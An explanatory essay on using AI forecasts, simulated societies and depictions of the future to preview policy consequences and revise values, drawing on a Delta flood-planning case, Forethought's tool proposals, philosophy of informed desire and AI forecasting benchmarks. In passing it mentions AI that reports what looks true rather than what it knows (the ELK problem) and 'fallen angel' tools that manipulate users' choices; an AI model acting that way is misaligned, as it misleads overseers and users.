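# Previewing the consequences of values and policies with AI forecasts, simulated societies and depictions of the future

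## What a preview of consequences is and who proposes it

A preview of consequences is a representation of what would follow from a choice, shown to people before they choose. Familiar examples are flood maps, budget projections and architects' models. A language model can provide other kinds by estimating how likely an outcome is if a government adopts a certain policy (a conditional forecast), playing the inhabitants of a simulated town, or writing a letter from someone living in 2060. Some city governments also keep digital twins, computer models of a real place that they update with data about it. Most previews help people pick a policy, but some researchers also want them to help people find out whether the values behind the policy are worth keeping.

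### The stages of a preview

Delta is a low-lying municipality of about 100,000 people at the mouth of the Fraser River in British Columbia. Around 2012, a planning group at the University of British Columbia prepared previews of how the town might cope with a rising sea. The project predates today's AI, but it had all the parts of a preview of consequences.

Someone has to choose which options to preview, and an option that isn't chosen gets no preview, however good it is. Flanders, Barron and colleagues (2012) offered four, which they called "hold the line", "reinforce and reclaim", "build up" and "managed retreat". The last means moving people, property and infrastructure off the floodplain.

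A model then predicts the consequences. The team took a sea level rise of 1.2 metres by 2100 from provincial guidelines for dikes. Added to a two-metre high tide and a one-metre storm surge, that rise brings the water to 4.2 metres, compared with 2.9 metres for the same tide and a 0.9-metre surge without it. As *A climate change adaptation planning process for low-lying communities* explains, the team used a hydrological model to work out what a breach of the existing dikes would flood, and assessed each scenario on economic, social and environmental indicators.

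Such a model produces mostly numbers, so its makers must decide separately how to depict them. The Delta group made two- and three-dimensional pictures and showed them to planners, engineers, elected officials and residents. According to *Preparing for the flood* (2012), a news item from the university, Flanders noticed that many people had "a very emotional response" when they first saw the images. Flanders was describing reactions to images he helped make, and his observation doesn't establish whether the viewers understood the risk better or were just frightened by it.

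Municipal staff and a working group of citizens then used the pictures and indicators to judge how well each strategy performed and whether residents would accept it. Acceptance limits which strategies a city can adopt. In neighbouring Surrey, planners initially favoured managed retreat for the seaside district of Crescent Beach, but by the end of the process they no longer considered it viable.

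Finally, the choice changes the world that the model described. If a council announces a retreat, buyers may stay away and owners may stop repairing their roofs decades before the water arrives. If it raises the dike, developers may build more houses behind it, and a breach would then do more damage than the model predicted. Publishing the preview could cause some of these changes before the council has decided.

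These stages can go wrong independently of each other. The list of options can be lopsided even if the hydrology is good, and a preview based on a fair list and a sound model can still end in a picture of the worst hour of the worst storm. Judging whether a preview is accurate therefore requires checking every stage, not just the model.

### Choosing a policy and revising values

Most of what happened in Delta didn't change people's values. Residents wanted dry houses, bearable taxes and a town that still felt like theirs, and the preview was supposed to show which option would give them the most of that. Someone can check in thirty years whether the dike held and what it cost. The check is imperfect because nobody can see what would have happened if Delta had chosen differently, but the result can be judged by the same standard residents used when they chose.

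Suppose a resident thought that staying on the shore was worth almost any sacrifice. After looking at the pictures, she cares more about keeping her neighbours together, wherever they live. Has her view of what matters improved?

Later approval is weak evidence that a revision of values was a good one. If the town moves, the people asked in thirty years will have grown up inland and may well find the old attachment to the shore a bit quaint. If it stays behind a higher wall, the people asked may find the idea of leaving appalling. Either group would approve of the values it had ended up with, whether the change had been wise or foolish.

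We can still partly check her change of values by asking whether the facts that moved her were true, whether a different and equally accurate set of pictures would have moved her the other way, and whether she would change back if she learned more. These questions test how she got to her new values, but no measurement of the town will settle whether those values are better.

### Language models, agent-based models and alignment

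A language model is a program trained on a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* describes this prediction task as the objective of the first stage of training. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. It writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Because people of all sorts wrote its training text, a user can also prompt it to answer as, say, a retired farmer in Delta. A model prompted in this way is a simulated respondent. Researchers have to ask actual retired farmers to find out whether its answers resemble theirs.

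An agent-based model is a different and older kind of program. It contains many agents that follow rules and interact, and the researcher observes what happens to the whole. The standard example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, around 1970. It uses a board with counters of two colours and some empty squares. A counter stays where it is as long as roughly a third of its neighbours share its colour, and otherwise it moves to an empty square. The rule doesn't require segregation, since a counter can stay where its colour is in the minority. After some rounds of moving, the board still sorts into large blocks of one colour. This result is hard to guess from the rule alone, which is a good reason to run the model.

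Schelling's counters follow a one-line rule. In a generative social simulation, language models play the agents instead, so an agent can read the news, argue with a neighbour and decide to sell its house. For Delta, such a simulation could be used to explore what the residents would do next, which hydrology leaves out.

Taylor Sorensen, who wrote a dissertation on AI alignment, defines it as making sure that an AI system understands and adheres to human values and preferences. *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* gives the researcher Paul Christiano's definition, that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. Both definitions leave open whose wants count, and whether they are the wants a person has today or those she would have after seeing where they lead. Sorensen objects that most work in the field treats human preferences as uniform,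 although they vary between people and even within one person. A widely used training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people rate a model's outputs and trains the model to produce what they rate highly, taking their existing preferences as given.

### Forethought's tools

The most detailed proposals for AI-made previews come from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argued that people who work on preventing human extinction and comparable catastrophes should speed up certain AI applications instead of waiting for the market to supply them. Its list included forecasting tools and AI that helps people reflect on moral questions. It reasoned that if AI progress is fast, a protective tool developed a few months sooner could arrive before the danger it guards against.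 The paper suggested that perhaps 30% of people in the field should already be focusing on this work.

A year later, Forethought published *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a series by Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues that describes what such tools might look like. Two of the tools, in the *Design sketches* (2026) on "strategic awareness", are literal previews.

One kind of preview is forecasting on request. A user types a question about the future as if searching the web, and gets back an estimate as good as that of a superforecaster (a person with an exceptional record in forecasting contests). The system first turns the vague question into several precise ones. "Would retreat work for Delta?" might become "If the council adopts a buyout programme next year, will half the households in the flood zone have moved by 2050?" It then checks how often similar things have happened,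 looks for what is special about this case, and produces a probability. It also has to explain how the precise question differs from what the user had in mind, because even a well-judged probability is a bad guide if it answers the wrong question.

The other is "scenario planning on tap". Here the user describes a situation and an intervention, and the system:

- fills in the details, asking her to settle the important ones or leaving them to vary
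- identifies the main actors and forces
- moves forward in time, with language models deciding what each actor does and a "game master" model judging the effects
- repeats the whole thing hundreds of times and looks for patterns
- reports how often each outcome occurred and which moments tipped the result, and lets her try other interventions

This is a generative social simulation combined with a research assistant. Forethought thinks that basic versions of both tools are already feasible, but sees a clearer way to improve the forecasts. Once forecasting questions resolve, developers can score the system and train it on the score. A scenario about 2030 is hard to check before 2030. Its builders can try the method on historical episodes or compare it with expert judgement, but neither check can establish for certain whether it has captured how the world works or only produced coherent stories.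 Any systematic bias in the game master would also affect all of the hundreds of repetitions. A user who sees "71% of runs" could easily mistake that figure, which describes only the simulator, for a real-world probability.

Forethought argues that a tool could be useful even if it hasn't been validated, because scenario planning has always been more about broadening people's thinking than about prediction. That seems right but incomplete. One foresight practitioner, commenting on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, objected that automated scenarios may narrow the options people consider.

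The *Design Sketches* (2026) on what Forethought calls "angels-on-the-shoulder" apply the idea to one person's daily life. A "guardian angel" would run in the background of someone's email, documents and phone. It would look for signs of a coming mistake, such as a legal risk, an unkind message or a decision made while exhausted. Depending on how serious the mistake seemed, it would do nothing, ask a gentle question or give an explicit warning. A companion tool would coach the user by asking questions that help her separate what she wants from what she thinks she ought to want.

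The guardian angel aims for decisions that the user will endorse later. This works well for the angry email, because her values will be much the same tomorrow morning and she will be glad she waited. It works less well for the coach. If months of conversation have shifted what she values, the coach has partly produced her later endorsement, which is the difficulty about Delta's future residents on a smaller scale. Forethought acknowledges that similar tools, which it calls "fallen angels", would manipulate or constrain people's choices. It also worries that if better foresight just requires more computing power, the rich will use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else, so it wants the tools spread widely.

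### Forecasting values instead of fixing them

Max Ghenis works at PolicyEngine, which builds software for calculating how policies affect households. He proposes forecasting values themselves. He argues that current methods align AI with preferences that may be biased or short-sighted and that will change anyway. In *Simulating Values*, a chapter of his book *Society in Silico*, he sets out four steps. Researchers would train language models on decades of opinion surveys, then test whether a model trained on data up to a given year can predict survey answers from later years. If it can, they would project what people would value after long reflection and without material scarcity. They would then align AI with that projection.

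The target would be a distribution of values across a future population. In Ghenis's made-up illustration, 30% of people put individual liberty first, 25% collective welfare, 20% care for the environment, and so on. An AI aligned to this distribution would prefer actions that rate well under many of these outlooks, be cautious where they conflict, and avoid anything catastrophic under any one of them.

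The proposal is attractive because its second step can be tested, unlike most theories of what people would want if they were wiser. But surveys record what people come to say under the influence of argument, fashion and backlash, not what they would say after ideal reflection. A model could therefore pass the test at step two perfectly without showing that its answers at step three are right. The test also covers a much shorter period than the proposal does. *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) describes having GPT-4o predict survey answers three years ahead, while the projection is meant to cover a century.

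Ghenis concedes that someone must decide what counts as reflection, and that this indirectly introduces values. His position on step four also differs between two texts. The book chapter presents the projection as perhaps the most responsible alignment target available, while the 2026 preprint treats a forecast of values as information for democratic debate, with no authority of its own. The preprint's weaker claim is much easier to defend.

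### Time to work out what to want

These proposals reflect a wider hope that AI might be able to help people find their ultimate values without knowing them first. Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* distinguishes two things an AI could learn when it "learns what I want". In ambitious value learning, it learns a person's preferences about the very long run, well enough to carry on without her. In narrow value learning, it learns the everyday aims she is pursuing, such as getting an appointment scheduled. The essay suggests that help with short-term goals may be all people need, because with capable assistants they could form and carry out very sophisticated plans.

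Christiano later worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows rather than what would look true to an observer. In the forum thread *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, he explains that ARC hopes to train AI to take actions that people like. When the AI understands something its overseers don't, they would use ELK to draw out the consequences of a proposed action and decide whether those consequences are good. Because the AI proposing the action would also provide the preview, the preview's value depends heavily on honest reporting.

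The ELK report, which the thread quotes, suggests a way to evaluate consequences too distant or strange for anyone alive to judge. A person judges only what happens to her over the next 24 hours and picks whom to trust with the judgement after that. She will usually pick herself tomorrow, but she could pick somebody wiser. That person picks the next, and so on, until a much better informed delegate can evaluate the far future. Each step is small enough for a person to judge, but even if each person approves the step they take, a long chain can still end somewhere that the first person would have rejected with good reason.

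A commenter in the thread raised a related worry that an obedient AI might lock in some people's present wants that they would disown on reflection, including wants to get ahead by hurting others. Christiano replied that he would be happy if AI gave people the time, space and safety to figure out what they want, and kept options open in the meantime. But he added that the kind of alignment he works on is no substitute for people deciding how they wish to reflect. If AI is to have a part in that, he said, people should decide when and how, rather than being forced into it by competitive pressure to deploy. He thought every proposal he had seen for AI to replace moral deliberation was really bad.

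The strong form of Ghenis's four steps is close to what Christiano rules out. Ghenis argues that decisions have to be made before people have finished reflecting, so a forecast of where their reflection would end is better than nothing. Christiano would rather use AI to give people the time to reflect.

Forethought's tools look compatible with Christiano's condition, since anybody can decline to use them. But Forethought expects that a good enough forecasting system could become "almost mandatory" to consult. A town council would have little choice about when AI enters its deliberations if its neighbours, insurers and creditors all used such a system.

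## Why seeing outcomes might justify a change of values

The main argument that a preview can improve a person's values, and not just her choice of policy, has three premises:

1. Her desires rest partly on ignorance of the things she desires.
2. Vivid and accurate knowledge of how things would turn out removes that ignorance.
3. A desire that survives this knowledge has more authority than one that doesn't, meaning that it is a better guide to what is good for her.

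If all three hold, a change of values that comes from seeing outcomes accurately is, other things being equal, an improvement.

This argument rests on what philosophers call the full-information account, the theory that what is good for a person is whatever she would want if she knew, and vividly grasped, all the relevant facts. Rosati (1995) traces it to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who considered the idea without developing it. Sidgwick imagined someone who desires a thing and has "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like.

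### Four versions of the better-informed self

In 1979, Richard Brandt turned the idea into a rough procedure. According to Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Brandt wanted "good" to mean "rational to desire", and he counted a desire as rational if a person would have it after "cognitive psychotherapy", in which she repeatedly and vividly represents to herself all the information that could affect the desire. The information comes from logic, the science of her day and whatever else public evidence supports. If a smoker's craving faded after she repeatedly pictured the lung ward, Brandt would call the craving irrational. He described the process as "value-free reflection" because only the facts are supposed to change her desires. Loeb (1995) objected that if only the science of her day counts, what is good for her depends implausibly on when she lives.

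Peter Railton defined a person's good, in the definition that Loeb quotes, as "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he were "fully and vividly informed" about himself and his situation and made no errors of reasoning. Philosophers call this better-informed self an ideal adviser. What the adviser would want for the actual person can differ from what the adviser would want for itself. A woman who knew every street of a town would have no use for a map, but she would want her actual self, who doesn't know the town, to take one.

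David Lewis's dispositional theory of value (1989) relies more on imagination. Lewis holds that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it when we had the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. By valuing a thing, he means desiring to desire it. Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Lewis's ideal judge has to imagine with complete accuracy but doesn't have to know every truth. Of the four versions, this one most directly supports showing people films and pictures.

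Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, extended the idea to humanity as a whole. In 2004 he proposed that a very powerful AI should act on our "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want "if we knew more", could think faster, had become the people we wish to be and had spent longer growing up together. "Coherent" means that the AI should act on these wishes where they converge. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, notes that the proposal closely resembles Brandt's and Railton's theories, so objections to them may also count against it.

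All of these theories are about what someone *would* want after going through a certain process, and they can be true even if nobody goes through it. A preview tries to take a real person through a small part of that process, perhaps in an hour in front of a screen.

### Why correct a desire at all?

The premise about ignorance is the easiest to accept. Sobel gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Ignorance can also keep people from wanting something good, as when a man who would love pineapple has never tasted it and has no wish to.

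But ignorance may explain only part of a person's outlook. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes quote David Hume's view that a desire is contrary to reason only if it rests on a false supposition or picks means that won't achieve its end. Suppose the Delta resident who wanted to stay on the shore loved it because she thought it kept her neighbours together. If the pictures show the neighbours leaving anyway, they correct her mistake about means. But if she loved the shore for itself and then stopped, she may never have believed anything false, and anyone making the argument has to explain why her later attitude is better.

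David Enoch argued in 2005 that the theories above, which hold that a person's desires make things good for her, can't explain why those desires should be corrected. He compared this to charging a watch's battery, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads, and a charged watch tracks it better. If the reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Likewise, he argued, correcting desires makes sense only if there is already a fact about what is good that the corrected desires track better.

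Sobel replies that the independent fact is about what the option would be like, and has no value built into it. Someone who wants a thing under a false impression wants, in a sense, the thing as she falsely imagines it. He compares this to finding out which ice cream a person likes best. A careful tester would have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she was equally hungry for each, and vary the order. The tester could do this double-blind, with no idea which flavour she ought to like best. The precautions give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and her liking then determines the result.

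This seems to answer Enoch, but it gives previews only limited support. Sobel says that an idealisation loses its justification to the extent that it falls short of a perfect forecast, and every preview falls short. His defence also covers only what is good for a person herself, and he concedes that treating desires as authoritative becomes much more contentious outside matters of taste. The resident's opinion about the shore may include a belief about what the town owes its poorer households. Even a perfect forecast of her own life after the move wouldn't show whether that belief was right.

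### Two accurate films of one life

Brandt wanted people to take in the facts "in an ideally vivid way". Velleman objects that this doesn't pick out any one way of representing them, because equally vivid representations of the same facts can leave a person with different desires.

For example, suppose the resident watches two films of her own life ten years after a managed retreat. Both films show the same Tuesday in the same inland town and contain the same facts. She sleeps through a storm that would once have kept her up. Her old next-door neighbour, who now lives two streets away, comes to supper. The bus to the water takes fifty minutes, so she goes about once a month.

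One film-maker films close up, at the resident's eye level, with long takes and natural sound. We hear the neighbour laughing, and the rain doesn't matter. The bus timetable is just a piece of paper on the fridge. The other film-maker uses a fixed camera across the street. Supper is two small figures in a lit window in a row of identical houses, and when the resident goes to the water, we watch her wait for the bus. After the close film, she prefers the retreat. After the distant one, she would rather stay in Delta behind a higher dike and accept the risk. Neither film-maker has lied to her, and she would score the same on a quiz about the facts after either film.

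Giving the viewer more facts won't help, since both films present the same facts. She could watch both, but the order might matter, and showing her both is just another way of presenting the same life.

A better suggestion, which follows from Sobel's reply to Enoch, is to trust whichever film comes closer to what the life would be like to live. If she cares about how her days will feel, that probably favours the close-up film. But she may have cared about the place itself, and about somebody still living there after she is gone. A close-up of her kitchen isn't necessarily more accurate about that, and the view from across the street might convey the loss better. To choose between the films, she has to know which of these things should matter to her, but she was watching them partly to find that out.

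She can still learn something from watching both films. If she wants to live near her neighbour after each one, that wish held in both styles, and she has some reason to trust it. Her preference between the retreat and the dike changed with the style, so the films haven't settled it for her. If she had seen only one style, she would have formed a firm opinion without knowing that it depended on the style.

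More vividness may also not always be better. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a man who knows that \$10,000 given to a malaria charity would probably save several lives, but is inclined to buy a grand piano. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would give the money away. In Carlsmith's other example, a man whose hand is trapped under a boulder will die unless he cuts it off. He can't bring himself to do it, though he would want to if he could reflect calmly. We think the first man needs more feeling and the second needs less, but we can't conclude that from the facts alone. We are relying on a prior view about which decision is better, and so is anyone who decides how frightening a flood film should be.

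### One judge for many lives

Someone who ranks possible lives has to grasp all of them. Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) and Rosati's paper object that no single person could do this from one standpoint.

In the reconstruction of Sobel's reasoning in Gwern's post, reports about a life may not be enough to judge it, because some experiences contain information that a person can get only by having them. So suppose that the informed self lives each life in turn and remembers them all. Sobel's counterexample is the first kiss. After living through many possible first kisses, she can't experience the next one as somebody who has never kissed anyone. If she instead forgets each life before starting another, she comes to each one fresh, but she may judge the same life differently at different times, and it is unclear which judgement should count.

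Several people have replied that this asks for too much. One commenter on Gwern's post compared a day spent reading a good book with a day spent being beaten up by angry baboons, and found the choice easy. In a 2006 thesis, Stephen Campbell proposed comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Murphy (1999) observed that the criticism applies to theories that require full information, and that a theory that requires less might avoid it.

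A preview requires much less than full information. Delta's residents compared four strategies for one town without first having to live every possible life. But a fully informed person has nothing left to learn that could change her mind, while someone who has learned only a little more may have moved away from what she would want if she knew everything. Suppose a resident learns how deep the water would be and decides to leave, then learns that the town would have three days' warning and decides to stay. If the preview had ended after the first fact, she would have been better informed than before but further from her settled view. So the premise that surviving desires have more authority is plausible for desires that survive *all* the relevant facts, but much weaker for desires that have survived only the facts selected for one presentation.

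### Choosing which informed self to follow

Carlsmith is sympathetic to the idea that what people should value depends on what they would value after some ideal process of reflection. But he notes that there are many such processes, and they may lead to different values. Someone who reads a certain novel before a certain philosopher may end up with different values from someone who reads them in the opposite order, even if both eventually read everything, and it is unclear which of them has reflected properly.

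One answer is to look for a neutral standard, and full information is the obvious candidate. But a person with full information would still have conflicting desires, and Carlsmith doubts that facts can settle how she should weigh them. He also points out that a version of her who held all the facts in mind would need a brain vastly larger than a human one, and might want things that her present self couldn't understand.

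She could instead pick the process that she trusts today. Yudkowsky's proposal includes something like this, because it refers to the people we wish we were. But she may be torn about who she wishes to be, and if she chooses the process based on her present wishes, nothing can correct those wishes. She could also follow the process that she would choose after reflecting, but that is circular. A process that amounted to brainwashing could easily convince her that it was the right one.

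One of Carlsmith's examples supports Ghenis's concession that deciding what counts as reflection involves value judgments. An altruist learns that reading a particular novel, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors, would turn him into an egoist. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of his reaction doesn't settle whether egoism is right for him or whether he should avoid the book.

Carlsmith still sees a use for better-informed selves. Nearly all of them may agree on a lot, such as not torturing cats, and agreement across very different processes is a reason to listen. (Yudkowsky's convergence condition relies on the same hope.) Where the selves disagree, Carlsmith would treat their views as advice that a person can weigh and sometimes refuse. A preview fits that role fairly well. The resident can treat her reaction to a film as advice from someone who has seen a little more than she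 had before watching, without having to obey it.

### Outcomes that change the person judging them

L. A. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having it and also changes what she fundamentally cares about. She illustrates this with a one-time chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted are delighted with their new lives, but they say you can't understand the appeal until you join them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* gives tasting durian for the first time as an example of an experience that teaches something new without changing what a person fundamentally cares about. Becoming a parent, Paul argues, usually does both, and so can emigrating or going to war.

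This directly challenges the premise that vivid knowledge removes ignorance. If Paul is right, a couple deciding whether to have a child can't get the knowledge they most want from any description, and they can't tell who they will be when they judge the result. But this dilemma arises only when a decision depends on what the new life would be *like*. It might affect a resident who wants to know how it would feel to lose the town, but not a council that wants to know how many houses will flood.

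Many philosophers think that Paul overstates how little we can know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes two kinds of reply. The first is that people can learn something about a new experience from similar ones they have had. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence about parenthood. Nathaniel Sharadin notes that parents lose sleep and money, and that many childless people know what that is like. Paul answered Harman that if caring for a sibling really taught someone what parenthood is like, then parenthood wouldn't be transformative for that person. This answer preserves Paul's definition, but it also means that whether an outcome is unknowable depends on who is considering it.

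The other kind of reply attributes the problem to limited imagination. Amy Kind argues that imagining parenthood is harder than imagining an evening of babysitting, but only by degree, so a person with a good enough imagination could work up from one to the other. Nomy Arpaly thinks that we often go wrong because some detail never occurred to us. Most people, for example, haven't considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. If Kind and Arpaly are right, previews can help, since a film or a well-researched letter can supply the details that people forget to imagine. Previews help least with the most radical changes, such as gaining or losing a sense, where the person has nothing similar to build on. A later section covers the evidence on how well people predict their feelings in more ordinary cases.

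A preview can also include testimony and statistics. Paul thinks that people should consult both before having a child, but that neither can reveal what it will be like for *you*. Sarah Moss adds that statistics can be hard to apply to an individual. Suppose half of the people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one, or who hasn't decided, can't take 50% as her own chance of finding it miraculous. With a transformative experience, it may be far from obvious which traits put a person in an exceptional group. If 80% of the people from a relocated town said they were content, a resident who had fished there all her life would want to know how many of the fishermen were content.

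Even with better statistics, asking Delta's future residents would still be a problem, because they would approve of whatever values they had ended up with. Similarly, every vampire might recommend being bitten, but Paul asks whether the bite has twisted their desires.

A related difficulty is that a vivid preview might itself cause some of the change in values that a person is still deciding whether to accept. On Paul's account, her values change partly because she learns what the experience is like, and a complete preview would teach her that. A less complete one would leave her with her old values and some of her ignorance. Kind's view that imagination comes in degrees suggests that she could learn a little at a time and stop to ask whether she welcomes the change so far. The resident could rent a flat inland for a winter before she votes on the retreat. That would tell her more than a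 film could, though Paul warns that some experiences permanently change even people who can go home afterwards.

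## Forecasting what a policy would cause

To compare a retreat with a higher dike, Delta's council needs a prediction of what each would cause. AI systems now answer many questions about the future roughly as well as skilled human forecasters. But researchers have mostly tested them on what will happen, rather than on what a decision like the council's would change.

### How a language-model forecaster works

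An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a program, called a scaffold, that takes the model through a research routine. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander describes trying one made by FutureSearch. He wanted to know whether a new philanthropic project would succeed in ending colds and other respiratory infections. "Succeed" is too vague to check, so he asked for the probability that the rate of colds would halve by 2040.

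The system first splits such a question into parts. Here the parts included whether anyone could develop a treatment that works against more than 200 viruses, whether it could get through trials in time, and whether people would use it for a mild illness. The system then searches for evidence on each part. Within two minutes, FutureSearch's system had started three subagents (copies of the model working on separate tasks) and read 16 websites. A system built by the company Cassi AI also discards pages that are irrelevant or out of date.

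Next, the model turns the evidence into a probability. The forecasting platform Metaculus publishes the prompt its bots use. Before answering, the model has to write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, a scenario in which the answer is no, and a scenario in which it is yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

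The same model can give different answers on different runs, so developers collect several estimates, often from several models, and combine them. If five runs give 4%, 5%, 7%, 9% and 30%, the median is 7%, so the outlier doesn't distort the result. Cassi instead has another model read the reasoning behind the estimates and choose a final number. When Metaculus pooled the best two to ten bots in a tournament, the pool seemed to do somewhat better than the best bot alone, but adding dozens of weaker bots made the pooled forecasts worse.

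Developers can also calibrate a system's forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If a system's 90% forecasts have come true only 80% of the time, its developers can shift its future 90% forecasts towards 80%.

FutureSearch's system took five minutes to give an answer of 7% to Alexander's question. It added that there might be no way to tell whether colds had halved, because the United States doesn't routinely count them.

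### The record against skilled humans

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score. For one question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a council will approve a new dike and the council approves it, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the council doesn't approve it, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25.

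Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. If she believes the chance is 70% and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she claims to be certain, it is 0.30.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), compares AI systems with superforecasters. It uses only questions whose answers aren't known yet, so a model can't have seen them in training. Some questions come from databases of prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts, and others from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In an earlier round of results, FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. It projected that AI would match the superforecasters in late 2026.

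AI seems to have caught up with superforecasters slightly early. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system led the table and was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on prediction-market questions. These questions are arguably the better test, since they often concern one-off events that can't be predicted from a trend. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) had still reported a lead for superforecasters on these questions, with a score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI (lower is better).

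The superforecasters in this comparison last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, though, and on different questions from the AI systems, so FRI adjusts the scores statistically for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems have beaten only superforecasters' performance at one point in time. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but FRI lists the same caveat and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The human sample is also small, with only 57 resolved market questions according to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's data.

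Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and bots the same questions at the same time. From January to April 2026, it ran a tournament with 173 bots, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of the top ten bots with those of the professionals, using a score on which zero means equal accuracy and negative numbers mean the bots did worse. The bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

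AIs took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to anyone, on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and how much Brent crude would cost. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares recent tournament successes to exhibition matches.

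These results suggest that AI roughly matches top human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. None of these contests tested whether AI can predict the effects of a policy.

### What a policy predicts and what it causes

The next step is to ask for conditional forecasts, which several companies already sell. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind superforecasters on conditional questions, but expected it to improve gradually.

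Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a council. Suppose that 1,000 towns consider a policy that has no effect. Half of the towns are in good economic times and half are in bad. Towns in good times have money to spend, so 80% of them adopt the policy, compared with 20% of towns in bad times. Whether or not a town adopts the policy, its chance of success (say, population growth) is 70% in good times and 30% in bad.

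| | Good times | Bad times | All towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the policy | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| ...and succeed | 280 | 30 | 310 (62%) |
| Don't adopt it | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| ...and succeed | 70 | 120 | 190 (38%) |

The chance of success appears to be 62% with the policy and 38% without it, even though the policy has no effect. The 24-point gap arises because the policy is more likely to be adopted in good times, when success is more likely anyway.

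Statisticians write the conditional probability as P(Y|A), the probability of success (Y) among towns that adopted the policy (A). They write the causal probability as P(Y|do(A)), the probability of success if someone made a town adopt the policy whatever its circumstances. Here P(Y|A) is 0.62, but P(Y|do(A)) is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, because half of all towns are in good times. The probability of success is also 0.5 if someone stops a town from adopting the policy, so the policy's effect is zero.

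For a town that has adopted the policy, 62% is the correct probability of success. A forecaster who gives that answer for every adopting town can expect a Brier score of about 0.236, while one who gives the causal figure of 50% can expect 0.25 (lower is better). So if developers train a forecaster on its scores for this kind of question, they train it to give the number that would mislead the council.

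The remedy in this case is to compare towns in similar circumstances. Among towns in good times, 70% succeed whether or not they have the policy. Alexander suggests that AI could make such comparisons on a large scale. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 possible combinations, which a human team would never work through but a language model can. If success is still more likely with the policy when everything else stays the same, that is evidence of a causal effect.

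This works only if the list of circumstances includes the ones that matter and leaves out anything the policy itself changes. If a dike attracts employers and their jobs attract residents, holding the number of jobs constant would hide part of the dike's effect. Deciding what to hold constant therefore requires an idea of how the policy works, which is much of what the council wanted to find out.

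Alexander mentions one company that already tries something like this, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. To test this kind of forecasting, FRI is using Freeciv, a free strategy game similar to *Civilization*. Researchers can observe a decision's causal effect directly by loading a saved game, changing only that decision and playing on many times, which they couldn't do with a real town.

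### Betting on decisions

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use betting to choose between policies. In a decision market, people trade contracts whose value depends on a later outcome if a particular decision is made. If it isn't, the organiser refunds all the trades. Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), gives the example of Tesla's board wondering whether to fire Elon Musk. People would bet on the share price if he is fired in one market and on the share price if he stays in another, and the board would pick the option with the higher price. Hanson calls government by this method futarchy.

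These prices are conditional forecasts, so the problem with the 1,000 towns applies to them too. If the board would fire Musk only when the company was already in trouble, the price for firing him would be low even if firing him would help.

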